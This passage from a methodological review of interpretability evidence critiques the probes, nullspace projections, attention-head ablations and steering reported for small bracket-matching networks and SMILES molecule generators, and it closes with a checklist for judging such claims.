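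The attention result does not hold for every network. Another training run produced a network of comparable accuracy whose first layer did the matching. Sharma and colleagues also trained four networks to make verbs agree with their subjects in simple template sentences. Blocking second-layer attention from verb to subject reduced three of the networks to chance, but the fourth failed only when this attention was blocked in both layers.

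Other networks do use depth. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a code model, trained with most of its weights at zero, that must choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and the size of that average represents the depth. If this account is right, an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with two brackets. It did, and it caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake from the proposed mechanism is stronger evidence than finding that accuracy drops when part of the model is damaged.

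### Removing a direction is not removing the information

Sharma and colleagues do not report fitting a new probe after the removal. Jiang mainly argues that without this check, neither a large loss nor zero loss shows whether the model needed the variable.

For example, suppose a network stores ring state $s$ twice, as $h = (s, s)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves $(0, s)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $s$ from the second copy without loss. The output degrades badly if later layers read the first copy and doesn't change if they read the second. In both cases $h$ still contains $s$, so neither result shows how the network behaves without ring state.

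Trained networks behaved like this example. In the first layer of Jiang's depth-trained transformers, removing the probe's direction lowered task accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe still reached 100% accuracy. In the last layer of Mamba, probe accuracy on the odd-or-even label was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's. Removing all of a probe's weight vectors at once didn't prevent this.

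An appendix by Sharma and colleagues seems to contain another instance. Removing the direction of their perfect probe for the most recent open bracket did far less damage than blocking attention. They take this as a sign that the network uses the bracket in its attention pattern rather than in its activations. But attention only fetches the bracket's type, which must then pass through the activations to reach the output. More likely, the type remained in other directions, so the near-zero result for depth might have the same cause.

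Jiang's alternative is iterative nullspace projection, a method by Ravfogel and colleagues. The researcher fits a probe, removes its direction, fits a new probe to what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. They then delete all the removed directions inside the running model and compare the loss in accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. The losses below are shares of the accuracy above chance, measured in layers with 128 dimensions and averaged over four training runs.

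| Label and network | Directions removed | Loss, probe's directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, transformer | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Depth, Mamba | 32 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Depth, LSTM | 32 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Odd or even, transformer | 96 on average | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Odd or even, Mamba | 72 on average | 0.46 | 0.00 |

For odd-or-even, removing a single direction reduced performance by less than 5%, but this wasn't enough to prove that the networks didn't use it. One Mamba run met the proper standard. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe performed at chance and the network's performance didn't drop, so the network evidently didn't need a linearly readable copy of odd-or-even at that layer.

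The depth figures are less conclusive. Even after 100 of the 128 directions were removed, a new probe on the transformer predicted 31% of depths correctly, compared with 9% for guessing. The random control was useless at that point because deleting 100 arbitrary directions alone worsened performance by 0.59. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, so a nonlinear encoding may survive.

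Jiang's result doesn't directly contradict that of Sharma and colleagues, who trained their networks to predict brackets. Jiang's networks had to output the depth itself, so it would be surprising if they could do that without using it. Jiang's procedure still applies to bracket prediction, because a claim that a network ignores depth requires removing the depth information until no probe can find it.

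The layer where a probe is most accurate can be the wrong layer for an intervention. In Mamba-130M, fine-tuned to predict depth, the probe was most accurate in the last layer (99.0%), but removing its direction there reduced the model's performance by only 0.7%. Four layers earlier, the same operation reduced it by 46%. Jiang also warns that researchers can easily fit the probe on one vector and edit another, because software may not return the vector that the intervention changes. One common library, for example, returns the last layer's activations after a final rescaling step.

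Sparse autoencoder latents also need such tests. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared latents aligned with a truthfulness probe to those that influence the output of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model. Removing latents that did both reversed up to 27% of answers. Removing equally large sets that only aligned with the probe reversed 6%, and removing random sets reversed 1%. A latent that passes every test for ring state may likewise have no influence on the next token.

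### What attention patterns can hide

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a network can solve bracket strings without attention that points sharply from each closing bracket to its opener, a pattern that looks like direct evidence of how a network works. The prefixes `[` and `[()` both require `]` as the next closing bracket, so the completed pair `()` must not affect the choice. This is possible if `(` and `)` contribute vectors that cancel. Only the brackets still open then remain in the sum, and the feed-forward step can identify the most recent one. This works even when attention is spread evenly over the whole prefix. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with even attention got more than 99% right.

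In such a network, the matching opener receives no more attention than any other token. The network may still depend on this connection, because blocking attention to the opener would remove a term that nothing else supplies.

Ordinary training produced a wide range of attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks from 40 random starting points on strings with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All reached at least 97% accuracy. On one 16-bracket prefix, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. Most of the learned patterns didn't direct attention to the openers. Sharma and colleagues found that nearly all their networks did this, perhaps because they used at least 20 bracket types and much longer strings.

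Weights can mislead in the same way. Wen and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large random transformer almost certainly contains a close approximation of any given smaller one, obtainable by setting some weights to zero. Two networks that do different things can therefore share any one weight matrix exactly. The proof shows only that this is possible, and trained networks may rarely be like this. Wen and colleagues also say that the result doesn't count against studies that trace a whole computation. It does mean that an attention map or a single matrix can suggest an intervention but can't replace it.

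### Ring and branch heads in a SMILES generator

For SMILES, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chemical Language Models* reports interventions on two models, MoLMFormer and SMI-TED. It concludes that both use the directions found by probes for chemical properties, SMI-TED in earlier layers than MoLMFormer. Varadi and colleagues studied ring digits and parentheses directly, in a 25-million-parameter generator with six layers of eight attention heads, trained on about 300 million canonical strings.

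For each head, they measured the share of attention that goes from a closing digit or parenthesis to its opener. They then switched the head off and measured how much the score of the correct token fell relative to control tokens, and what share of 10,000 generated strings were valid molecules. Almost all of the intact model's strings are valid. In the table, L2H7 means head 7 in layer 2.

| Head | Attention to opener | Fall in correct token's score | Valid strings without the head |
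|---|---|---|---|
| L2H7 (rings) | 0.307 | 0.51 | 79.6% |
| L1H2 (rings) | 0.033 | 4.98 | 25.4% |
| L2H3 (branches) | 0.490 | 0.58 | 63.7% |
| Ten random heads, average | – | – | 90.3% |

L1H2 barely attends to the opening digits, yet removing it does by far the most damage. Removing L2H7, which does attend to them, leaves validity only 10.7 points below the random average. Varadi and colleagues call L2H7 a pointer that tracks the open state and L1H2 a writer that drives the output. L2H7 can't feed L1H2 within the same step because it is in a later layer.

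The evidence that L2H7 tracks open ring bonds is weak. The opener of a closing `1` is always the most recent earlier `1`, so a head that attends to the last copy of the current token would find it without tracking which rings are open. A string that reuses a digit, such as `C1CC1CC1CC1`, can separate the two explanations. The third `1` opens a new ring, so a head that attends to the last copy would attend from there to the second `1`, while a head that matches ring bonds need not. The measure also starts from the closing digit, after the model has written it, so it can't explain how the model predicted that digit.

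Parentheses are a better test because a `)` doesn't always match the most recent `(`. It usually does in strings with few nested branches, though. Scoring only the closing parentheses of branches that contain another branch would remove the shortcut of picking the most recent `(`.

The average over ten random heads also doesn't show how much they differ. If only 80% of strings stay valid for some of these heads, the result for L2H7 is unremarkable. L1H2 clearly stands out from the average, but its fairest comparison is with the other seven heads in its layer. A small effect may also understate a head's importance. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, removing all eight first-layer heads together did far more damage than the individual removals combined, because the heads could compensate for one another.

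Validity is a coarse measure because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. A string is invalid if a ring bond or parenthesis stays open, if an atom has too many bonds, or if an aromatic ring can't exist as written. Removing a head that passes on the previous token or the type of the last atom could cause any of these errors. Switching a head off can also give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

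A small risk of error at each token can also make many strings invalid. If strings have 40 tokens and each token carries the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, the 25.4% validity without L1H2 corresponds to a risk of 3.4% per token, and the 63.7% for the branch head corresponds to 1.1%.

The fall of 4.98 in the correct token's score, a factor of about 150 in odds, is more specific than validity because it concerns ring closures. But it doesn't prove that the head carries ring state. Rings in drug-like molecules mostly have five or six atoms, so the head might instead supply the distance from the last digit, which is a good guide to when a closing digit is due. Varadi and colleagues say their evidence doesn't rule out other pathways.

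Matched pairs would allow a more direct test. The researcher could replace L1H2's output at token 11 of `CCCCCC1CCCC` with its output from `C1CCCCC1CCC`, instead of switching the head off. If the head carries ring state, this replacement should make the end of the string more likely, while substituting its output from `CCCCOC1CCCC` should have little effect. Pairs with different numbers of atoms since the last digit would separate ring state from distance.

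## Checking published claims about ring state and valence

Two papers on small SMILES generators report probe accuracies of 98% or more for labels that visible symbols partly reveal. Jindal and Ju probed for ring state and nesting depth, while Varadi and colleagues probed for the number of bonds an atom can still form. Both teams also intervened in their models, so the probes aren't their only evidence.

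### One block, eight passes

Jindal and Ju's model, SMolLM, has a single transformer layer and applies it eight times in a row, with each application called a pass. They trained it on 249,455 drug-like molecules, each written as ten randomized SMILES. With 53,000 parameters, it generates valid strings 95.3% of the time, compared with 87.6% for an ordinary transformer ten times its size. A version with 206,000 parameters reached 98.0%. Every pass uses the same weights, so differences between passes can't come from different weights, as they can between ordinary layers.

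Their main claim is that the model deals with parentheses first, ring bonds second and valence (how many bonds each atom may form) last. The revised version of the paper gives these results for the activations, where "best latent" means the sparse autoencoder latent with the highest correlation:

| Measure | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth, best probe | 98.4% at pass 3 | 99.2% at pass 3 |
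| Ring state, best probe | 98.0% at pass 5 | 98.6% at pass 4 |
| Ring digits, best latent | 0.99 at pass 3 | 0.93 at pass 3 |
| Nesting depth, best latent | 0.64 at passes 2 and 8 | 0.55 at pass 4 |
| Ring state, best latent | 0.64 at pass 5 | 0.75 at pass 4 |

In the small model, the ring-state probe started at 79% after pass 1. The revised abstract by Jindal and Ju cites generation errors, probes and an attention-head ablation as evidence. It no longer mentions sparse autoencoders, though the paper still reports them.

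### What 98% accuracy on ring state means

The revised version defines ring state as which ring digits are currently open. This improves on the first version but still allows several ways of scoring. For example, benzimidazole, `c1ccc2[nH]cnc2c1`, is 16 tokens long for a model that reads single characters, and the score for giving the same answer at every token depends heavily on what counts as correct.

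| What the probe has to get right | Best constant answer |
|---|---|
| Whether any ring bond is open | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| The exact set of open digits | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Each of the digits 1 to 9, scored separately | 134 of 144 (93%) |

The third option is unlikely, because a constant answer would probably beat the 79% at pass 1. That 79% might already be impressive under the second option, but no better than a constant answer under the first. The correlations with latents add to the uncertainty, since they need a single number per position, not a set of digits.

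The paper's text and tables include no majority-rate, token-lookup or untrained-network baseline. They also omit the easiest baseline, a probe at "pass 0", before the layer has run. SMolLM uses position information only in its attention step, so a linear probe at pass 0 amounts to a token lookup. Its score would show how much of the 79% the current character explains.

The current character can't explain the rise from 79% to 98%, however, because the probe can read it from the start and later passes can't make it more informative about ring state. The extra 19 points must come from other characters or from position. Raw counts of ring digits aren't enough for a linear probe either, so the network probably computes something nonlinear. But an untrained layer applied eight times does too, and its scores might also rise over the passes, though it would be surprising if they reached 98%.

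Evidence that doesn't depend on probes also supports the claim. The model rarely leaves a ring bond open when it ends a string, so it must have some information about open ring bonds at that point. It remains uncertain whether the probe reads the same information, and whether the passes build it up in the order that Jindal and Ju describe.

### Does depth really come before ring state?

Depth would tend to be readable first even if the model had no preference for parentheses, because a linear probe can subtract one count from another but can't compute whether a count is odd or even. Jiang found the same order in networks trained on those two labels. The order in SMolLM may therefore reflect what is easy to compute with a linear probe.

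The timing is also less certain than it looks in the table. In the larger model, the two probes peak only one pass apart, which is within the noise level given in the appendix. Between the first version of the paper and the revision, the small model's peaks moved from pass 4 to pass 3 for depth and from pass 6 to pass 5 for ring state. Peaks are also unreliable because once a curve levels off, its highest point can fall almost anywhere on the plateau. A better measure would be the pass at which each probe first reaches, say, 90% of its maximum gain over its baseline.

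Jindal and Ju say the latents show the same order, but in the larger model the best latents for depth and ring state both peak at pass 4. A given latent's peak also shifted by up to two passes between training runs. The near-perfect latent for ring digits is a symbol detector. The best ring-state latent in the small model was the best of 512, and its correlation of 0.64 means it explains about 41% of the variance. In the earlier example with three small molecules, the latent that was simply inactive at `O`, `=` and parentheses reached 0.58. Without a breakdown by token, 0.64 is weak evidence that any latent tracks rings.

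### Which errors disappear first

Errors in generated strings are better evidence, since no probe is involved. Jindal and Ju trained separate versions of the larger model with different numbers of passes and classified the invalid strings. With one pass, 23.0% of strings had parenthesis errors (the paper calls them bracket errors), 12.8% had ring errors and 31.0% had valence errors. With two passes, the figures were 1.3%, 1.9% and 6.2%. Most errors of all three kinds disappeared at the same step, between one pass and two, though parenthesis errors fell by the largest proportion.

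They also generated strings from the trained eight-pass model's activations after each pass and assigned each invalid string to a single error class. If the program checks parentheses first, then rings, then valence, a string with an unmatched parenthesis never reaches the other two checks. The last two columns below correct for this by counting only the strings that reached each check.

| Pass | Parenthesis errors | Ring errors | Valence errors | Ring errors among strings checked for rings | Valence errors among strings checked for valence |
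|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.1% | 45.1% | 11.6% | 71% | 62% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 45.1% | 22.3% | 51% | 52% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 22.1% | 23.3% | 23% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 8.8% | 13.8% | 9% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 2% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1% | 3% |

The apparent early rise in valence errors occurs only because more strings get far enough for the program to check their valence. After the correction for this, parenthesis errors clearly fall first, while ring and valence errors fall nearly together, with ring errors slightly ahead from pass 3. The correction is rough, because strings that pass the early checks may also represent simpler molecules. The final output step was trained to read pass 8, so the rows for early passes understate what the model has computed by then.

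The output is good evidence that parentheses come first, but only weak evidence that rings come before valence. Neither result shows how the model represents ring state. Parentheses could come first because they are easy to count, or because most branches in drug-like molecules are short.

### The attention head for parentheses

Jindal and Ju switched off each of the four attention heads at each of the eight passes, one combination at a time, and generated 2,000 strings for each. In the larger model, switching off one particular head at pass 1 raised parenthesis errors by 23 percentage points and left ring and valence errors unchanged. Switching off the same head raised parenthesis errors by 17 points at pass 2, 5 at pass 3 and under 2 at later passes. Switching off any other head had an effect of less than 2 points at every pass.

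This is good evidence that the head matters for matching parentheses, regardless of the probe results. General disruption to the network would probably have caused other errors too. The head's output was also the smallest of the four at pass 1 in all three training runs, so the size of the change can't explain its effect.

In a more puzzling control, removing the whole of pass 1 lowered validity by only 0.5 points, about a fiftieth of the drop from removing the one head. Jindal and Ju conclude that the effect is specific to the head and not a general sensitivity to early damage. That seems right, but the result also means that the model doesn't need pass 1. When the whole pass is removed, the second pass receives the original token vectors and can do the same computation with the same weights, which leaves a seven-pass model. When only the head is removed, the rest of the layer still runs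 and outputs an activation that lacks the head's contribution, and the later passes apparently can't repair it. So the experiment shows that running pass 1 without this head disrupts the later passes, which is a narrower claim than that parenthesis matching happens at pass 1.

The result also comes from the larger model. In one training run of the smaller model, the most damaging head raised parenthesis errors by only 3 points at pass 1, and Jindal and Ju conclude that the smaller model spreads the task over several heads. But the average over three runs was 10 points, so the other two must have averaged 13 or 14. The 3-point effect therefore looks more like a difference between runs than a property of small models.

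The ablation is inconclusive about ring state. No single head at a single pass was needed to close rings, but a head switched off at one pass may do the same computation at the next. Switching a head off at all eight passes at once would test this.

### What would settle the ring-state claim

Jindal and Ju have released 89 trained checkpoints, so the missing tests would need little computing. The first step is to report how the probe scores ring state, what the majority rate is, and how digits inside square brackets, such as the 3 in `[NH3+]`, are treated. The next step is to run a probe at pass 0 and probes on several random layers, each applied eight times.

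The two spellings of pentylcyclohexane, `C1CCCCC1CCCCC` and `CCCCCC1CCCCC1`, would test the trained model on matched positions. SMolLM suits this test better than MolFormer because it was trained on randomized SMILES, so both spellings should be familiar. If the probe still distinguishes them at tokens 5 and 11, the next step is to swap activations at token 11 after each pass and measure the probability that the string ends. If swapping changes that probability from pass 5 onwards but not at pass 2, that would be much better evidence about timing than a probe's peak.

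### Predicting how many bonds an atom has left

Varadi and colleagues' valence claim concerns their 25-million-parameter generator, the one with the ring and branch heads. They labelled each atom with the number of bonds it could still form, from 0 to 4, given its element, its charge and the bonds already written. They trained a separate probe on each of the six layers, which they number from 0.

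| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.36% | 97.17% | 98.96% | 99.08% | 98.85% | 97.38% |

They conclude that the activations encode valence constraints deterministically. The 95% interval for layer 3, from 99.03% to 99.14%, describes only sampling error, and a lookup table scored on as many positions could have an interval just as narrow.

Much of this label can be inferred from nearby symbols. For example, we can count the bonds each atom in 2-cyanoacetamide, `NC(=O)CC#N`, has left when its symbol appears, given that carbon normally forms four bonds, nitrogen three and oxygen two.

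| Atom | N | C | O | C | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol before it | start | `N` | `=` | `)` | `C` | `#` |
| Bonds left | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The constant answer "3" is right for four of the six atoms, and the best answer for each element is right for five. Using the preceding symbol as well gives the right answer for all six. The rule is to take the element's usual number of bonds and subtract three after `#`, two after `=`, none at the start of the string and one otherwise. It works beyond this molecule, for any uncharged, non-aromatic carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or halogen written without square brackets. Atoms in square brackets are also fairly easy to handle, because the tokenizer keeps them whole and a token such as `[O-]` includes the charge. Aromatic atoms need a convention for counting their bonds, and the paper doesn't state one.

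The accuracies by layer fit this explanation. The element is available from the start, and one attention step can fetch the preceding symbol, so a score in the low eighties followed by a jump to 97% is about what one would expect. The same accuracies would also fit a model that computes valence. Varadi and colleagues report no baseline for the element or its neighbours, and no results for an untrained network, so both explanations remain possible.

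The label becomes much harder if it also covers positions after the atom itself, which the phrase "for each atom at each position" may mean. When a branch closes, the next bond attaches to the atom before the branch, and the nearest symbols no longer identify it. These two strings have the same ten tokens in a different order:

- `C=CC(CCO)C`
- `CCC(=CCO)C`

In both strings, token 9 is `)` and follows `CCO`. The carbon that receives the next bond has two bonds left in the first string and one in the second, because the branch in the second string begins with a double bond. The position, string length, next token and every prefix count are the same, so a predictor that uses only those cues will be right exactly half the time. A probe that reliably separates many such pairs would be good evidence that the model tracks bonds across a branch.

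If most of the scored positions are easy, the probe could reach 99.08% overall and still do poorly on the positions that need this kind of tracking. For example, if those made up 3% of positions and the probe got all the others right, it would need to get only about 69% of the hard ones right to reach 99.08%.

### What steering adds

Varadi and colleagues also took a "valence direction" from the layer-3 probe and added multiples of it to the activation at 1,000 points where the model had to choose a bond. A positive multiple should make the model behave as if the atom could form more bonds. The table gives the average change in each bond symbol's logit (score).

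| Multiple added | Single (`-`) | Double (`=`) | Triple (`#`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.033 | −0.019 | −0.053 |
| −1 | +0.014 | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| +1 | −0.009 | +0.009 | +0.022 |
| +2 | −0.007 | +0.017 | +0.047 |

Triple bonds gain the most and single bonds lose, which is the right order. This shows that changing the direction affects the output in roughly the predicted way, which a probe alone couldn't establish.

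The effects are tiny, however. At a multiple of +2, the score of a triple bond rises by 0.054 relative to a single bond, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.054} \approx 1.06$. If the odds had been 100 to 1 in favour of the single bond, they would now be about 95 to 1. Few decisions changed, and Varadi and colleagues suggest that the model can stay valid when its activations are disturbed, but a disturbance this weak is little test of that. Larger multiples would show whether the effect grows or whether the direction has little influence on the model.

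They stress that the shifts are monotonic, meaning that adding more of the direction pushes the scores further the same way. This is nearly true of the table (the single-bond column departs slightly from the trend at the end), but it is weak evidence. A network responds almost linearly to a small enough change, so nearly any direction would produce steady shifts that reverse with the sign. The relevant evidence is the order of the three bonds, and a random direction would produce this order about one time in six if all orders were equally likely. The paper includes no random directions for comparison.

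The table also leaves out the usual way to write a single bond, which is to write the next atom directly. The `-` token is a rare alternative. Testing whether steering moves the model away from single bonds would require adding up the probabilities of all the atom tokens.

The direction itself is also in some doubt. A probe for five values has five sets of weights, and the paper doesn't explain how it got one direction from them. The direction may partly separate carbon, which has many bonds to spare, from oxygen and the halogens. Pushing an activation towards "more bonds left" might then only make the atom look more like carbon, which forms more triple bonds than oxygen does. Fitting the direction on carbons alone would remove that possibility.

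A sharper test would split the results by how many bonds each atom has left. If the model uses the direction as a count of remaining bonds, `=` should become more likely mainly where one bond is left, since one more would make a double bond legal. Where three are left, a double bond is already legal, so the effect should be smaller. An equal rise everywhere would point to the direction making multiple bonds more likely regardless of how many bonds are left. At token 9 of the two strings above, `=` is legal only in the first, so swapping activations there would test the same thing without relying on the probe.

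In their conclusion, Varadi and colleagues describe a single causal direction that controls bond predictions. Their appendix on limitations is the better, more careful summary. There, they call the evidence for the mechanism correlational and warn that a linear probe may pick up statistical patterns the model doesn't use in its computation.

### A checklist for readers

1. Can you recompute the label from its definition? SMolLM's "which ring digits are open" allows scorings where a constant answer gets 50% or 93% on the same molecule.
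2. What does the most common answer score? Without that figure, the 79% at pass 1 could be impressive or worthless.
3. What does the current token give away, and what do its neighbours add? For valence, the element and the symbol before it are often enough.
4. How does an untrained network score? SMolLM needs a random layer applied eight times, since repetition alone might raise the score.
5. Does the probe still work where the easy cues agree? The `)` in `C=CC(CCO)C` and `CCC(=CCO)C` is such a place for valence.
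6. If one label appears earlier than another, are they equally hard for the probe? Depth is a subtraction and ring state isn't, so their order in SMolLM is weak evidence about the model.
7. Does the intervention concern the same variable and the same model as the claim? The clearest ablation in SMolLM is about parentheses, in the larger model, and doesn't support the ring-state claim.
8. How large is the effect, and what would a random change of the same size do? The valence direction shifts the odds by about 6%, with no random direction beside it.
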